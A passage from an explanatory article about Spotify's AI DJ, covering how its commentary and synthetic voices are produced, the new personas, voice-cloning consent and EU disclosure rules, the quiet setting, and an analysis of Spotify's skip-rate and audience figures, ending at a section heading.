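Some facts also go out of date. One of Spotify's sample explanations calls a Dead Rabbitts song the band's "latest single", which stops being true when they release another. If DJ stores its scripts or reuses facts about artists, it needs a way to remove outdated lines.

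The synthetic voice can mispronounce a name even when the script is correct. It could rhyme the singer Sade's name with "made", for example, and checking the text would not reveal the mistake. Someone has to listen to the result or supply the pronunciation along with the text.

The best-known complaints about errors in Spotify's AI audio concern the AI podcast it made for Wrapped in 2024, in which two synthetic hosts chatted about a user's listening. In December 2024 the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that some users said the hosts mispronounced artists' names, got basic facts wrong and sounded slightly sarcastic. Spotify built the podcast with Google's NotebookLM, which turns source material into a conversation. DJ had its own Wrapped edition that year, but the complaints in the article aren't about it. They do show that Spotify was willing to release AI audio with noticeable mistakes.

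One user described the podcast as "two uncanny voices repeating data points". DJ could sound similar when it has a listener's statistics but nothing interesting to add, since lines like "you played this 41 times" are accurate but quickly get dull. Training probably also produces stock phrases. If editors keep approving a certain kind of opening, the model will use it more, and a phrase that sounds fine once can become irritating by the tenth session. For Wrapped, Spotify gave the model its earlier reports. The same method would help here, but it is unclear whether DJ uses it.

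### Whether the new personas have their own scripts

Spotify doesn't appear to have said whether the nine personas added in November 2026 differ in what they say or only in how they sound. The two Spanish personas need a script in Spanish. The seven English ones could all read the same script, since the voice is added after the text is written, and that would cost the least.

An Irish or Indian voice might also sound odd reading phrases written for an American one. Spotify considered the user's country when choosing words for the Wrapped reports, so it knows how to vary the language. It could do the same for each persona by adding a few lines about character and vocabulary to the prompt.

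To find out how a persona affects the commentary, listeners would need to compare many remarks from each one. Switching personas and replaying the same song isn't enough, because the model may word its remarks differently each time, even for the same persona.

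## How the voices are made and who the nine new ones are

After the language model writes a remark, text-to-speech software reads it aloud. Spotify hasn't published the design of its system, but most modern systems work in broadly similar ways. The general method explains how a company can add nine voices at once without recording nine people reading every script.

### From a script to a voice

Making a voice starts with recordings of a person speaking and a transcript. A model receives the transcript and predicts how it should sound. Software compares the prediction with the real recording and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. After enough training, the model can read out sentences the speaker never said.

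Many systems learn from thousands of speakers. The model picks up what they have in common, such as how English sentences rise and fall, and represents each speaker's sound as an embedding, much as a recommender system does with songs. A new voice then needs far less recording. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. A company whose subscribers will hear a voice for hours would want much more than three seconds of recording, in a range of moods.

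Suppose the finished script is "You played this 41 times in 2021. Here's 'Paper Lanterns'." A typical system turns it into sound in five steps:

1. It writes out anything that isn't an ordinary word, so "41" becomes "forty-one" and "2021" becomes "twenty twenty-one". Music is full of traps here, such as P!nk, blink-182 and AC/DC.
2. It converts the words into speech sounds. "Live" rhymes with "five" in "live album" but with "give" in "live and let die".
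3. It decides how long each sound should last, how high it should be and how loud.
4. It produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. With 80 frequency bands and 80 time steps a second, a six-second remark takes 38,400 numbers.
5. A program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. At 24,000 samples a second, the same remark takes 144,000 numbers.

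Some newer systems, including VALL-E, merge several of these steps. They predict a sequence of codes for short pieces of sound, much as Text2Tracks predicts codes for songs, and a decoder turns the codes into audio.

An accent affects more than the last step, because the system needs different speech sounds for the same script. American and Irish speakers, for example, usually pronounce the "r" in "car", while most English and Australian speakers don't. The melody of a sentence also differs between accents.

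The third step has the most effect on how lifelike a voice sounds. In the example, stressing "41" makes the DJ sound impressed, while stressing "you" makes it sound accusing. Both are valid readings of the same script, which makes training difficult because a model that learns the average of many good readings tends to sound flat. Developers get around this by giving the model extra information about the delivery they want, or by having it pick one plausible reading instead of averaging them all.

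### What Spotify bought with Sonantic

Sonantic, founded by Zeena Qureshi and John Flynn, specialised in expressive delivery. Spotify announced in June 2022 that it would buy the company, which was already known for recreating the voice of the actor Val Kilmer. Kilmer had lost much of his voice after treatment for throat cancer. He took part in the project, and Sonantic built the model from old recordings.

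Eight months before DJ launched, Spotify said it might use the technology, for example, to tell people about upcoming recommendations when they aren't looking at their screens, which is largely what DJ does. Spotify also expected high-quality voice to help increase its share of people's listening over the long term, so it had commercial as well as artistic reasons for the purchase.

Qureshi, who had become a product director at Spotify by the time DJ came out, listed pacing, projection, emotion and emphasis as the traits that made the voice realistic. Pacing depends mostly on how long sounds and pauses last. Emphasis combines length, pitch and loudness. Projection changes the balance of frequencies in a voice as well as its loudness, so turning up the volume on a murmur won't make it sound like a person addressing a room. Emotion draws on all of these.

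Qureshi also said Spotify had found that a human-sounding voice was "key" to helping listeners connect with DJ, which presumably means a robotic voice reading the same lines would have done worse. Spotify published no such comparison, and Qureshi had just sold Spotify a company that makes human-sounding voices. Spotify also claims that commentary makes people more willing to try a song, but that claim is about having commentary at all, whatever the voice sounds like.

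It is unclear whether Sonantic's technology also produced the November voices. Spotify has used other suppliers for synthetic speech. In 2023, for example, it used OpenAI's technology in a trial that translated podcasts into other languages and imitated the host's voice.

### Casey, Nell, Fabi and the others

These are the nine personas Spotify added in November 2026:

| Persona | Language | Accent |
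|---|---|---|
| Casey | English | American |
| Tess | English | American |
| Lane | English | American, Southern |
| Nell | English | British |
| Declan | English | Irish |
| Sam | English | Australian |
| Nisha | English | Indian |
| Nico | Spanish | Mexican |
| Fabi | Spanish | Mexican |

The new voices differ in manner as well as accent. *Spotify Tambah Pilihan Kepribadian DJ AI, Pengguna Bisa Atur Gaya Suara* (Prayoga, 2026), an Indonesian report based on Engadget's coverage, describes them as ranging from laid-back to more cheerful and interactive.

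Some listeners had asked for different voices on the Spotify Community forum. One praised DJ but called its voice terrible and asked for a non-American accent. Another wanted a female voice, which DJ had in Spanish, with Livi, but not in English. These are only a handful of complaints, but they match the voices Spotify added.

A new accent won't satisfy everyone, though. A British listener on the same forum found both the DJ's style and its accent grating, and called the style the bigger issue. That listener may not be much happier with Nell if the jokes and enthusiasm are the same as X's.

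The accents cover DJ's audience unevenly. Americans get three new voices, plus X, while DJ has no local English accent for Nigeria or the Philippines. The gap is wider in Spanish. Both new voices are Mexican, so listeners in Madrid or Buenos Aires still can't choose a local accent.

### X, Livi and the voices from May

Jernigan, whose voice Spotify chose for X, was the company's head of cultural partnerships and had hosted several of its podcasts. Spotify called him "a natural first pick" because listeners already liked his voice and personality. His podcasts would also have provided plenty of clean recordings for training, but Spotify hasn't said whether it used them.

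To find a voice for Livi, Spotify held what it described as an extensive international casting call. It chose one of its own editors, Quiroz Roa, who had helped launch Spotify's EQUAL programme in Mexico. Her voice did best with test users, who said it was like getting recommendations from a friend. Spotify didn't publish the number of testers or candidates.

That makes Livi's reported replacement a little surprising. Nico and Fabi are Mexican too, so Spotify can't have dropped her to change the accent. Two guesses are that Quiroz Roa no longer wanted the role, or that newer technology made it easier to start again.

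The four personas from May 2026 came with short character sketches in Spotify's announcement:

| Persona | Language | Spotify's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Maïa | French | Effortlessly cool, and treats listeners as friends with great taste |
| Ben | German | Warm and present, without trying too hard |
| Alex | Italian | Warm and grounded, and connects knowing music with feeling it |
| Dani | Brazilian Portuguese | Eclectic, and excited to share what comes next |

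Three of these descriptions would suit almost any radio presenter, and "warm" is used for both Ben and Alex. They are more useful for casting the voices than for telling listeners what they will hear.

### Whose voices they are

X appears to be the only one of the fourteen current personas that Spotify has publicly linked to a named person. The local teams behind the four voices from May might have recorded them, helped choose actors, or done something else. Spotify doesn't appear to have said whether the nine November voices are modelled on real people.

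The voices need not each be based on one person. A company can clone one speaker's voice, or it can use a model trained on many speakers to generate a voice that isn't any one speaker's. Even then, real people supplied the training recordings.

The distinction matters most to the person whose voice could be recognised. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. So anyone who knows the person behind a cloned DJ voice would probably recognise them, and might not realise that they never said those words.

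Spotify hasn't published the terms for Jernigan or Quiroz Roa either. Both took part openly, and Jernigan has promoted DJ in public, so there is no reason to doubt that they agreed. But the model can still produce speech in an employee's voice after they leave the company, or use it to introduce songs they dislike. It is unclear whether either of them is paid for the use of their voice on top of a salary, can withdraw it, or has any say over the scripts.

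OpenAI has shown that a company can disclose more without naming the actors. After the actor Scarlett Johansson objected in May 2024 that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like her, OpenAI described how it had cast its five voices from more than 400 submissions. It said it paid the actors above top market rates and would keep paying them as long as it used their voices. It withheld their names to protect their privacy.

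The law is starting to require some of this detail. Since January 2025, California has not enforced contract terms that let a digital replica do work a person would otherwise have done, if the contract isn't reasonably specific about the intended uses and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. Whether this rule protects any of DJ's speakers depends on where they work and what they signed.

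### Whether the voice changes what people think

Experiments suggest that people respond to a voice's accent and apparent personality, even when these have nothing to do with the quality of the information. None of the four studies discussed in this section tested a music DJ.

The best evidence on accent is fairly old. In *Similarity is more important than expertise* (2007), Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues had 96 American and Swedish participants listen to a speaker with an American or Swedish accent give tourist information about an American or Swedish city. People preferred the accent like their own and rated that speaker as more knowledgeable, even when the city was in the other speaker's country.

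If this carries over, an Irish listener might trust Declan over Lane on country music. But unlike the participants in the experiment, Spotify listeners can choose their voice, and some will want one because it doesn't sound like home.

In *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (2001), Nass and Lee had introverts and extroverts visit a bookselling website where a synthetic voice read out reviews. The researchers made the voice sound introverted or extroverted by changing settings such as its speed and pitch range. Although the speech was obviously artificial, participants recognised the intended personality, preferred the voice whose personality matched their own, and thought better of the reviews it read.

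A second experiment, on an auction site, also varied the personality of the text, and people preferred a voice whose personality matched the words. This is a reason for Spotify to write separate scripts for its personas, because listeners could like a laid-back voice less when it reads excitable copy.

Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked listeners to judge whether voices were human or AI-generated. They compared real people's voices with clones of particular people's voices and with synthetic voices not copied from a specific person.

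| Type of voice | How often listeners judged it human |
|---|---|
| Real person | 62 per cent |
| Clone of a real person | 58 per cent |
| Synthetic, with no specific original | 41 per cent |

By this measure, Spotify would get more realistic personas by cloning real speakers. The gap may have narrowed since, as the technology has improved quickly. Listeners also rated both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than the human ones, and some of the AI voices as more trustworthy. (Dominance may not be what people want from someone who interrupts their music.)

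All of this concerns first impressions, but a DJ listener may hear the same persona for months and grow tired of it. Liking a voice is also different from liking the song it introduces. A product review contains information the listener needs to make a decision, whereas a DJ listener can wait five seconds and hear the song.

Spotify could find out by assigning personas at random, keeping the songs and scripts the same, and comparing skips over several weeks. Comparing people who switch to Nisha with people who stay with X wouldn't work, because those who change the voice probably already care more about DJ.

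### Telling listeners that the voice is synthetic

Listeners don't always realise that a presenter is synthetic. The Australian radio station CADA broadcast a weekday music show for months with a host called Thy, and in April 2025 its owner acknowledged that Thy was AI. The voice came from an employee in the company's finance department.

Spotify was much more open about X. In 2023 it advertised "Your very own personal AI DJ" in a post that the Alloa Advertiser reproduced, and the voice introduced itself as an AI. When Spotify added spoken requests in 2025, it again called X an AI DJ and identified Jernigan as the model for the voice.

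Its more recent wording is vaguer. The text of the May 2026 announcement doesn't use the term "AI" and includes the line "Meet your new DJs". The help page calls DJ "your personal music companion". Neither is deceptive on its own, and few people would imagine that a human presenter had recorded remarks about what they listened to in 2021. But someone who started using DJ this year could understand less clearly what they are hearing than someone who started in 2023.

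In the European Union this is now a legal matter. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains three rules that could apply to DJ:

- **Interaction.** The provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know it is AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and must come by the first interaction at the latest.
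- **Marking.** The provider of a system that generates synthetic audio must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- **Deepfakes.** Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake professionally must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

DJ takes requests and answers them, so the interaction rule probably covers it. Spotify could argue that DJ is obviously an AI, though that was easier to argue when the feature was called "AI DJ". Spotify wouldn't need this argument if the nine new personas gave a spoken introduction like X's original one, but it is unclear whether they do.

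A machine-readable mark could be a watermark, a pattern in the audio that software can detect but people can't hear. It would help show that the speech was generated if somebody cut a few of X's sentences out of a session and passed them off as Jernigan's own words. Spotify doesn't appear to have said whether it watermarks DJ's speech.

The deepfake rule fits less well. X resembles an existing person, but a listener who knows that X is an AI isn't being fooled. The rule would matter more if Spotify stopped telling listeners that X is an AI. It may not apply at all to a persona with no recognisable original.

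The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50, three months before the new voices arrived. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule. DJ has been available in the EU since 2023, so such an extension could cover it unless the new voices count as a new system. The proposal didn't extend the deadline for telling people they are dealing with AI. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

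Spotify has set a stricter standard for musicians than for DJ in at least one respect. In 2026 it announced "AI Persona" badges for artist profiles that don't represent an actual human, and said it hoped artists would disclose this themselves. The badge concerns an artist's public identity, not how they made the music, so it doesn't apply to DJ. But Spotify calls its DJ voices personas too, and it could easily tell listeners which ones have a real person behind them.

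## What the quiet setting removes and what it leaves

Listeners who don't like any of the fourteen voices can now turn most of the talking off. Spotify gives these steps for its iOS and Android apps:

1. Search for "DJ" and tap it.
2. Tap the three dots, which are horizontal on iOS and vertical on Android.
3. Tap "DJ Commentary" and select an option.
4. Tap "Restart DJ".

The same menu has an entry called "Pick your DJ", for changing the language and voice.

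The restart is a small nuisance, because someone who wants quiet halfway through a good run of songs has to interrupt it. It may also mean that the app stores some commentary in advance, since the setting could take effect at the next song if the app fetched each remark at the last moment. But requiring a restart could also just be the easiest way to build the setting.

Spotify's instructions cover only phones and tablets. It is unclear whether the menu also exists on computers, or whether a choice made on a phone carries over to a car or smart speaker. Spotify's main and Australian help pages don't limit the setting to particular languages, so French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese speakers can probably use it too.

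### What the DJ still says

Spotify says that with commentary off, DJ "plays music without talking between tracks". It doesn't specify what speech remains, and press reports differ. Begeek and El Khyat report that the voice still speaks when a session starts and when the listener asks for different music, and El Khyat calls these announcements brief. According to other coverage, the DJ speaks at the start and end of a session.

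Begeek and El Khyat are more likely to be right, because DJ plays until the listener stops it, and a spoken goodbye at that point would be odd. A short reply to a request is more useful, since it tells the listener that DJ has understood. But Spotify's help pages don't confirm either version.

| Moment | With commentary | With the quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
| A session starts | DJ speaks | Brief announcement |
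| One song follows another | DJ speaks every few songs | No talk |
| DJ changes the theme by itself | DJ may introduce the change | Probably no talk |
| The listener asks for different music | DJ speaks | Brief announcement |
| The listener asks a question about a song | DJ or the chatbot answers | Unclear whether the answer is spoken |

The third row is an inference from El Khyat, who mentions announcements only when someone changes the music manually.

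Some people will miss the talk. One forum user liked hearing X name the bands that were coming up, because DJ didn't show a queue of songs. With the quiet setting, that listener wouldn't know what was next until it started playing. Listeners also lose the remarks about why DJ chose a song, although they can get some of the same information by asking. Spotify's suggested questions include "How many times have I played this song?" and "Who are this artist's influences?"

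### Three years of requests for silence

Listeners had been asking for a quiet setting since DJ's first year. In a thread on Spotify's forum titled *AI DJ, please be quiet and just play my music. Thanks*, a user asked for a way to turn off the voice and hear only music. Spotify marked the idea as a "New Suggestion" on 2 October 2023 and said staff would look into it once it had enough votes. Spotify released the setting just over three years later.

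A broader request, *Change/ Disable voice personality of AI DJ*, did better. The user who started it quoted Spotify's rules, under which an idea becomes a "Good Suggestion" with more than 50 votes in under three months and a "Live Idea" with 180 in under six months. Spotify brings Live Ideas to its team's attention. It made the request a Live Idea on 3 March 2025, but still stated in its notice that staff would review the idea once it had enough votes. Spotify released the setting twenty months later.

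The votes are weak evidence of how many people wanted quiet. Even 180 votes would be about one for every 520,000 of DJ's 94 million listeners, but most people never visit the forum, and those who dislike the voice may just stop using DJ. The request also asked for a different voice or no voice, so a vote for it could mean either.

In the comments, many people liked DJ's choice of songs and disliked only the talk. Several said that because of it they had stopped using DJ or usually turned it off. One complained in *Change/ Disable voice personality of AI DJ* that the voice said nothing valuable, quickly became tiresome and often talked over the beginning of songs. The same person said that DJ's transitions cut off the ends of songs, and asked for a separate switch for the transitions. The quiet setting should stop the talking over songs, but Spotify hasn't said that it changes the transitions.

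Other listeners complained that the voice didn't suit the music. One who plays a lot of ambient music described X breaking the mood with a burst of slang, followed by "Next up, it's Enya." Another, who listens mostly to jazz and classical, felt the voice was laughing at her "dopey old lady choices". A calmer persona might be enough for them, but it wouldn't help the person who called the commentary "a rude interruption to the music" and didn't care what the voice was like.

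A few people wanted both, including one commenter in *Change/ Disable voice personality of AI DJ* who sometimes liked the radio-presenter style and at other times wanted less commentary. Spotify gave a similar reason for the setting. According to Begeek, the company's example was a dinner at home, where a voice from the speaker would interrupt the guests' conversation. Spotify may also have been responding to the complaints, as El Khyat assumes, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

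### The claim that talk reduces skipping

Letting people turn off the commentary looks like a mistake if it makes them skip less, as Spotify has claimed several times. When it took DJ to more countries in 2023, Spotify said that listeners who heard commentary were more willing to try something new, or to hear a song they might have skipped. Jernigan was firmer in a radio report that Michigan Public carried in 2024, saying Spotify knew from its data that people are "less likely to skip" a song after hearing stories about it and learning why Spotify recommended it. The report also linked the commentary to longer listening.

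Without the research, nobody outside Spotify can check how large the effect is or how the company measured it. Suppose, for example, that Spotify compared songs the DJ introduced with songs that followed without commentary. The introduced songs might come first in a section, where the DJ might put its safest choices. People would then skip them less even if the DJ said nothing.

Jernigan's version also combines stories about the music with personal remarks about the listener. Either could produce the whole effect, and Spotify would benefit from knowing which, since it can reuse only the stories.

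The other two figures Spotify published with the claim don't help much, because they concern DJ as a whole and can't separate the effect of the talk from that of the songs. In its 2024 announcement of the Spanish voice, Spotify said that people listen to more Spotify in the week after they first try DJ than in the week before. But people may try a new feature when they have more time for music, such as at the start of a holiday, and their listening would have risen anyway. Spotify also said that the median DJ listener spends more time with DJ than listeners of any other recommended set spend with that set. DJ plays without end, which alone could explain the difference.

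Spotify's research on written explanations is a little more relevant, since the explanations increased clicks in some cases. But listeners can ignore a line of text, while a spoken remark delays the music or plays over it, so the same explanation could work well in writing and badly when spoken.

### How the claim and the setting can both make sense

Spotify's claim is about an average, and an average can hide large differences between occasions. Suppose that half of all DJ listening is attentive, by people with a phone in their hand, and the other half is background music at dinner. The skip rates here are invented:

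| Occasion | Skip rate without commentary | Skip rate with commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive listening | 40 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Dinner | 20 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Average | 30 per cent | 28 per cent |

Commentary reduces skipping overall, as Spotify claims, but slightly increases it at dinner. If the people at dinner turn commentary off and everyone else leaves it on, the average skip rate falls further, to 27 per cent. In this case, Spotify would be right to offer the quiet setting even though commentary reduces skipping overall.

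Skips are also an incomplete measure of what people want. Someone carrying plates at a dinner party may let the DJ finish a remark they dislike because their hands are full. Spotify would record no skip, but that person might choose a normal playlist next time.

So the setting doesn't show that Spotify has given up on its claim, but it doesn't support the claim either. Spotify could have added the setting because commentary works for most people but not all, or because the benefit proved too small to justify annoying anyone.

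### A test that would settle it

As with the personas, Spotify could run a randomised experiment to find out whether the commentary affects skipping. It would randomly assign half of a large group of DJ listeners to hear commentary and the other half to use the quiet setting, and choose songs the same way for both. The two halves would be alike on average in taste, patience and other ways, so any difference in skipping too large to be chance would come from the commentary.

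The required size depends on how small an effect Spotify wants to detect. A standard approximation for the number of observations in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual skip rate and d is the change to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. With 5 per cent significance, the test would report an effect about one time in twenty when none exists. With 80 per cent power, it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7, which people usually round up to 16.

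If people normally skip 30 per cent of songs and commentary reduces that to 29 per cent, the calculation is 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01², or 33,600 observations per group. Larger effects need far fewer:

| Skip rate falls from 30 per cent to | Observations per group |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | about 1,340 |
| 27 per cent | about 3,730 |
| 29 per cent | 33,600 |
| 29.5 per cent | 134,400 |

The formula assumes that the observations are independent, as if each listener contributed one song. Twenty songs from one person provide less information than one song each from twenty people, because some people skip constantly and others hardly ever do. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of songs per listener and r measures how alike one person's responses are. With 20 songs each and an r of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so Spotify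 would need about 97,400 songs per group, from roughly 4,900 listeners. The two groups together would include about one in every 10,000 DJ listeners, so Spotify would have enough listeners for the test.

Spotify could make the test more sensitive by having the software mark the songs DJ would have introduced in the quiet group, and comparing only those with the songs it did introduce in the other group. If DJ introduces one song in four, and an introduction lowers that song's skip rate from 30 to 26 per cent, the average skip rate over all songs falls by only one percentage point. Detecting the four-point difference takes 2,100 marked or introduced songs per group, or about 8,400 songs of ordinary listening per group.

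Before starting, Spotify would have to decide what counts as a skip. Someone who presses the button while X is still talking may be rejecting the talk and not the song, which can't happen in the quiet group. One fair rule would be to count a song as skipped if the listener hears less than 30 seconds of the music, but it would still be worth recording presses during the talk separately.

Spotify would also need to track people who stop using DJ. Suppose that 90 out of 100 listeners skip 28 per cent of their songs and the other ten, who can't stand the voice, skip 48 per cent. The average is 30 per cent. If those ten stop using DJ, the average drops to 28 per cent, and the commentary appears to have reduced skipping even though no listener skips less than before. The test should also compare how many people come back and how long they listen, ideally over several weeks.

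Some people in the commentary group would find the menu and turn the talk off. Spotify should still count them in the commentary group, because removing them would leave a group of people who like commentary. Counting them makes the measured effect smaller, so the test needs more observations. If a tenth of the group switched, a one-point effect would shrink to 0.9 points, and the test would need about 41,500 observations instead of 33,600.

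### Why Spotify can't just compare the people who chose silence

It would be much easier to look at everyone who has turned commentary off since November and compare their skipping with everyone else's. This could give a badly wrong answer. Take 1,000 people who mostly play music in the background and skip 20 per cent of songs, and 1,000 attentive listeners who skip 40 per cent. Assume that commentary has no effect on any of them. If 800 of the background listeners and 200 of the attentive ones choose silence, the results look like this:

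- The quiet group skips 24 per cent of songs.
- The commentary group skips 36 per cent.

The whole difference in skipping comes from who chose which option, even though commentary seems to cause a huge increase. The opposite error is just as possible. If the people who turn off the talk are generally impatient, they will also skip more songs, and Spotify could wrongly conclude that the lack of commentary makes people skip.

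Comparing each person before and after they change the setting controls for differences between people but not between occasions. Someone who turns the talk off for dinner and back on for the drive to work is listening in different places, probably to different music, and with different access to the skip button.

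## What the figure of 94 million listeners means

The figure of 94 million is probably the number of Premium users who have ever tried DJ, and it is probably out of date. In May 2026 Spotify wrote that DJ had helped personalise listening for 94 million Premium users "since launching in 2023". That wording describes a running total, which counts someone who tried DJ once in 2023 the same as someone who plays it every morning.

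In November TecStudio reported more than 94 million Premium listeners. The word "listeners" is weak evidence that Spotify had switched to counting people who currently use DJ, because TecStudio was writing in Portuguese and drawing on TechCrunch's coverage.

### Why the number barely moved

The 94 million figure is a running total, so it can only rise. The DJ gained an average of 2.4 million new listeners a month in the roughly 39 months between its launch and May 2026. At that pace, the total would have passed 108 million by November.

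Spotify published the 94 million figure in the same post that announced DJ's launch in Brazil, France, Germany and Italy, so it can't include many people there. If the November figure was up to date, and Spotify would have reported 95 million had DJ reached it, then fewer than a million people tried DJ for the first time in six months across the old and new markets combined, which would be a terrible result for the launch.

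The simplest explanation is that Spotify reused the May figure. Putting "more than" in front of an old total keeps it true indefinitely.

The number could instead be a count of current users, but then newcomers would have had to match the number of people who left. That would be quite a coincidence while DJ was expanding, and the May wording suggests otherwise. Most people who were curious about DJ may also have already tried it, which could explain slower growth in the United States but not in countries where DJ had only just arrived.

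### Why 31 per cent of subscribers don't use DJ

*Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* (Cobb, 2026) gives the number of Premium subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 as 306 million. *Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026) gives the same number, but both articles report Spotify's own results, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

The 94 million listeners accumulated over more than three years, while the 306 million subscribers were counted at one point in time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 30.7 per cent, but this is not the share of subscribers who use DJ. The 94 million includes people who used DJ in 2023 and cancelled Premium in 2024, who are no longer among the 306 million. It also includes current subscribers who tried DJ once and disliked it.

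The number of current listeners depends on how many people kept Premium and how many of those kept using DJ. Spotify hasn't published either share with the total, so these are invented:

| Of the 94 million, still subscribe | Of those, used DJ in the past month | Monthly DJ listeners | Share of 306 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 70 per cent | 63 million | 20 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 40 per cent | 32 million | 10 per cent |
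| 75 per cent | 15 per cent | 11 million | 3 per cent |

All three rows are compatible with Spotify's announcement.

However, 31 per cent may be about right as the share of current subscribers who have ever tried DJ. If the total had reached 108 million by November and 15 per cent of those people had cancelled, about 92 million would remain, or 30 per cent of subscribers. The growth missing from the out-of-date total would roughly offset the cancellations.

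Not every subscriber can use DJ. Spotify (2026) told investors in May that it operated in 184 markets, and DJ had reached just over half that number by November. DJ's listeners must therefore make up a somewhat larger share of the subscribers who can use it than of all subscribers. The difference is probably modest, because DJ is available in most of Spotify's biggest markets.

### Comparing DJ with other features

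Spotify describes the audiences of its features in several ways, which makes them hard to rank. These figures all date from May 2026:

| Feature | Spotify's figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | 94 million Premium users | Since launch in 2023 |
| Video podcasts | Over 500 million users | Reads as a running total |
| Collaborative playlists | Over 45 million people | Each month |
| Jam, for listening together | Almost 50 million people | Not stated |

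Based on the figure of 94 million listeners, DJ looks twice as popular as collaborative playlists. If it had 32 million monthly listeners, as in the middle row of the earlier table, it would be less popular than they are.

The co-chief executives, Alex Norström and Gustav Söderström, gave audience figures for the other three features in their opening remarks to investors, but not for DJ. This might mean that DJ's current audience is unimpressive, or just that they had other things to promote that day.

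Spotify uses a stricter measure for the company as a whole. Its financial filings define a monthly active user as someone who has played anything for more than zero milliseconds in the past 30 days. The DJ total isn't limited to a 30-day period, and Spotify didn't specify how long a person has to listen to be counted. The total could include someone who taps the DJ button by accident and leaves after two seconds.

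### The first eight days

Spotify's oldest figures for DJ are its most carefully defined. A few weeks after the launch, Spotify reported that people spent 25 per cent of their listening time with DJ on the days they used it, and that more than half of first-time listeners came back the next day. A footnote limits both results to eligible Premium users on mobile in the United States and Canada, from 22 February to 1 March 2023. DJ came out on 22 February, according to Tech Brew's *Spotify’s new AI DJ is bringing the new flavor to your ear*, so the data cover its first eight days.

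The 25 per cent covers only the days on which a person used DJ. Someone who listened for an hour a day and used DJ for 15 minutes on two of the eight days would fit the figure exactly, but DJ would account for only 30 minutes of their eight hours of listening, or about 6 per cent.

It also matters how Spotify calculated the average. Take two people on one day:

- Ana listens for five hours, including 30 minutes of DJ, which is 10 per cent.
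- Ben listens for 30 minutes, including 12 minutes of DJ, which is 40 per cent.

The two listeners' percentages average 25, but together they spent 42 of their 330 minutes with DJ, or about 13 per cent. Spotify didn't say which method it used.

The next-day figure is more impressive. Many people try a new feature once and forget about it, so getting more than half of them back within a day is a good start. However, DJ was new that week, and the first people to try it were probably unusually keen. In 2026 Spotify said that most subscribers return on more than 25 days a month. If early DJ users had similar habits, most of them would have opened the app the next day anyway and only had to choose DJ again.

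Spotify's data end before 2 March, so they can't show whether people who first tried DJ on 1 March returned the next day. If Spotify counted those people as not returning, the true rate is higher than its figure.

Eight days is too short to show whether people still use DJ after a month, let alone three years. The results also come from two countries and one voice, so they are a poor guide to how often people in Brazil listen to Dani.

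### How 80 per cent can return every week while most people leave

Weekly return rates are even easier to misread, because they can sound like the share of people who keep using DJ after trying it. If Spotify said that 80 per cent of DJ listeners return each week, that could be true even if four out of five people who tried DJ had stopped using it.

Suppose DJ has 100 listeners this week, of whom 75 use it every week and 25 are trying it for the first time. If all the regulars return next week but only five of the newcomers do, the return rate is 80 per cent.

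Now suppose the 75 regulars are the only ones left of 375 people who tried DJ earlier. Then 400 people have tried it in total, and only 80 will use it next week. The rate is high because it doesn't count the 300 people who had already left before this week.

The 80 per cent figure could describe a loyal core of listeners or a feature that loses nearly everyone within three months. If every listener has an 80 per cent chance of returning each week, and nobody who leaves comes back, only about 11 out of 100 are left after ten weeks.

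Spotify's choice of which users to count and what to count as a return can raise the rate further. If it counted only people who had used DJ at least three times, it would exclude most of those who disliked it. The rate would also be higher if Spotify required people to come back in at least one of four weeks rather than in all four.

A better measure would be how many of the people who first used DJ in a particular week, including those who listened for only a minute, used it one, four and 26 weeks later. Spotify's 2023 figure for next-day use works this way, but it covers only that one day.

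### Engagement figures from 2025 and 2026

When Spotify introduced spoken requests in 2025, it said that DJ "listener engagement" had nearly doubled over the preceding year. It didn't define engagement, which could mean the number of listeners, the hours they spent with DJ or how often they used it.

The definition matters a lot because total hours can double without anyone liking DJ more than before. That would happen if DJ went from ten million people listening for two hours a month to 20 million people doing the same. If the same ten million went from two hours to four, DJ would have become much more appealing. If Spotify meant total hours, a larger audience explains at least part of the increase, because DJ had gained a Spanish voice and opened in 18 more countries in July 2024.

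At its May 2026 investor day, Spotify reported nearly 20 per cent more interaction with "DJ messages". It credited the increase to early use of its Large Taste Model, an AI system trained on what people do in the app. The messages could be the spoken commentary or text the app shows alongside it. An interaction might be a tap, a reply or a request for something else, and such a request could mean the listener didn't like what was playing.

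The increase is also relative, so if people used to respond to five messages out of 100, they would now respond to nearly six. The comparison seems to be between DJ with the new model and DJ without it. That helps in deciding whether to keep the model, but it doesn't show whether people listen more because DJ exists.

Spotify's recap of the investor day doesn't include the total hours people spend with DJ. That figure would be a better guide to DJ's importance than the 94 million, because people who tried it once would add almost nothing to it. The number of monthly listeners would also help, since a few heavy users can account for most of the hours.

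### Whether DJ keeps people subscribed

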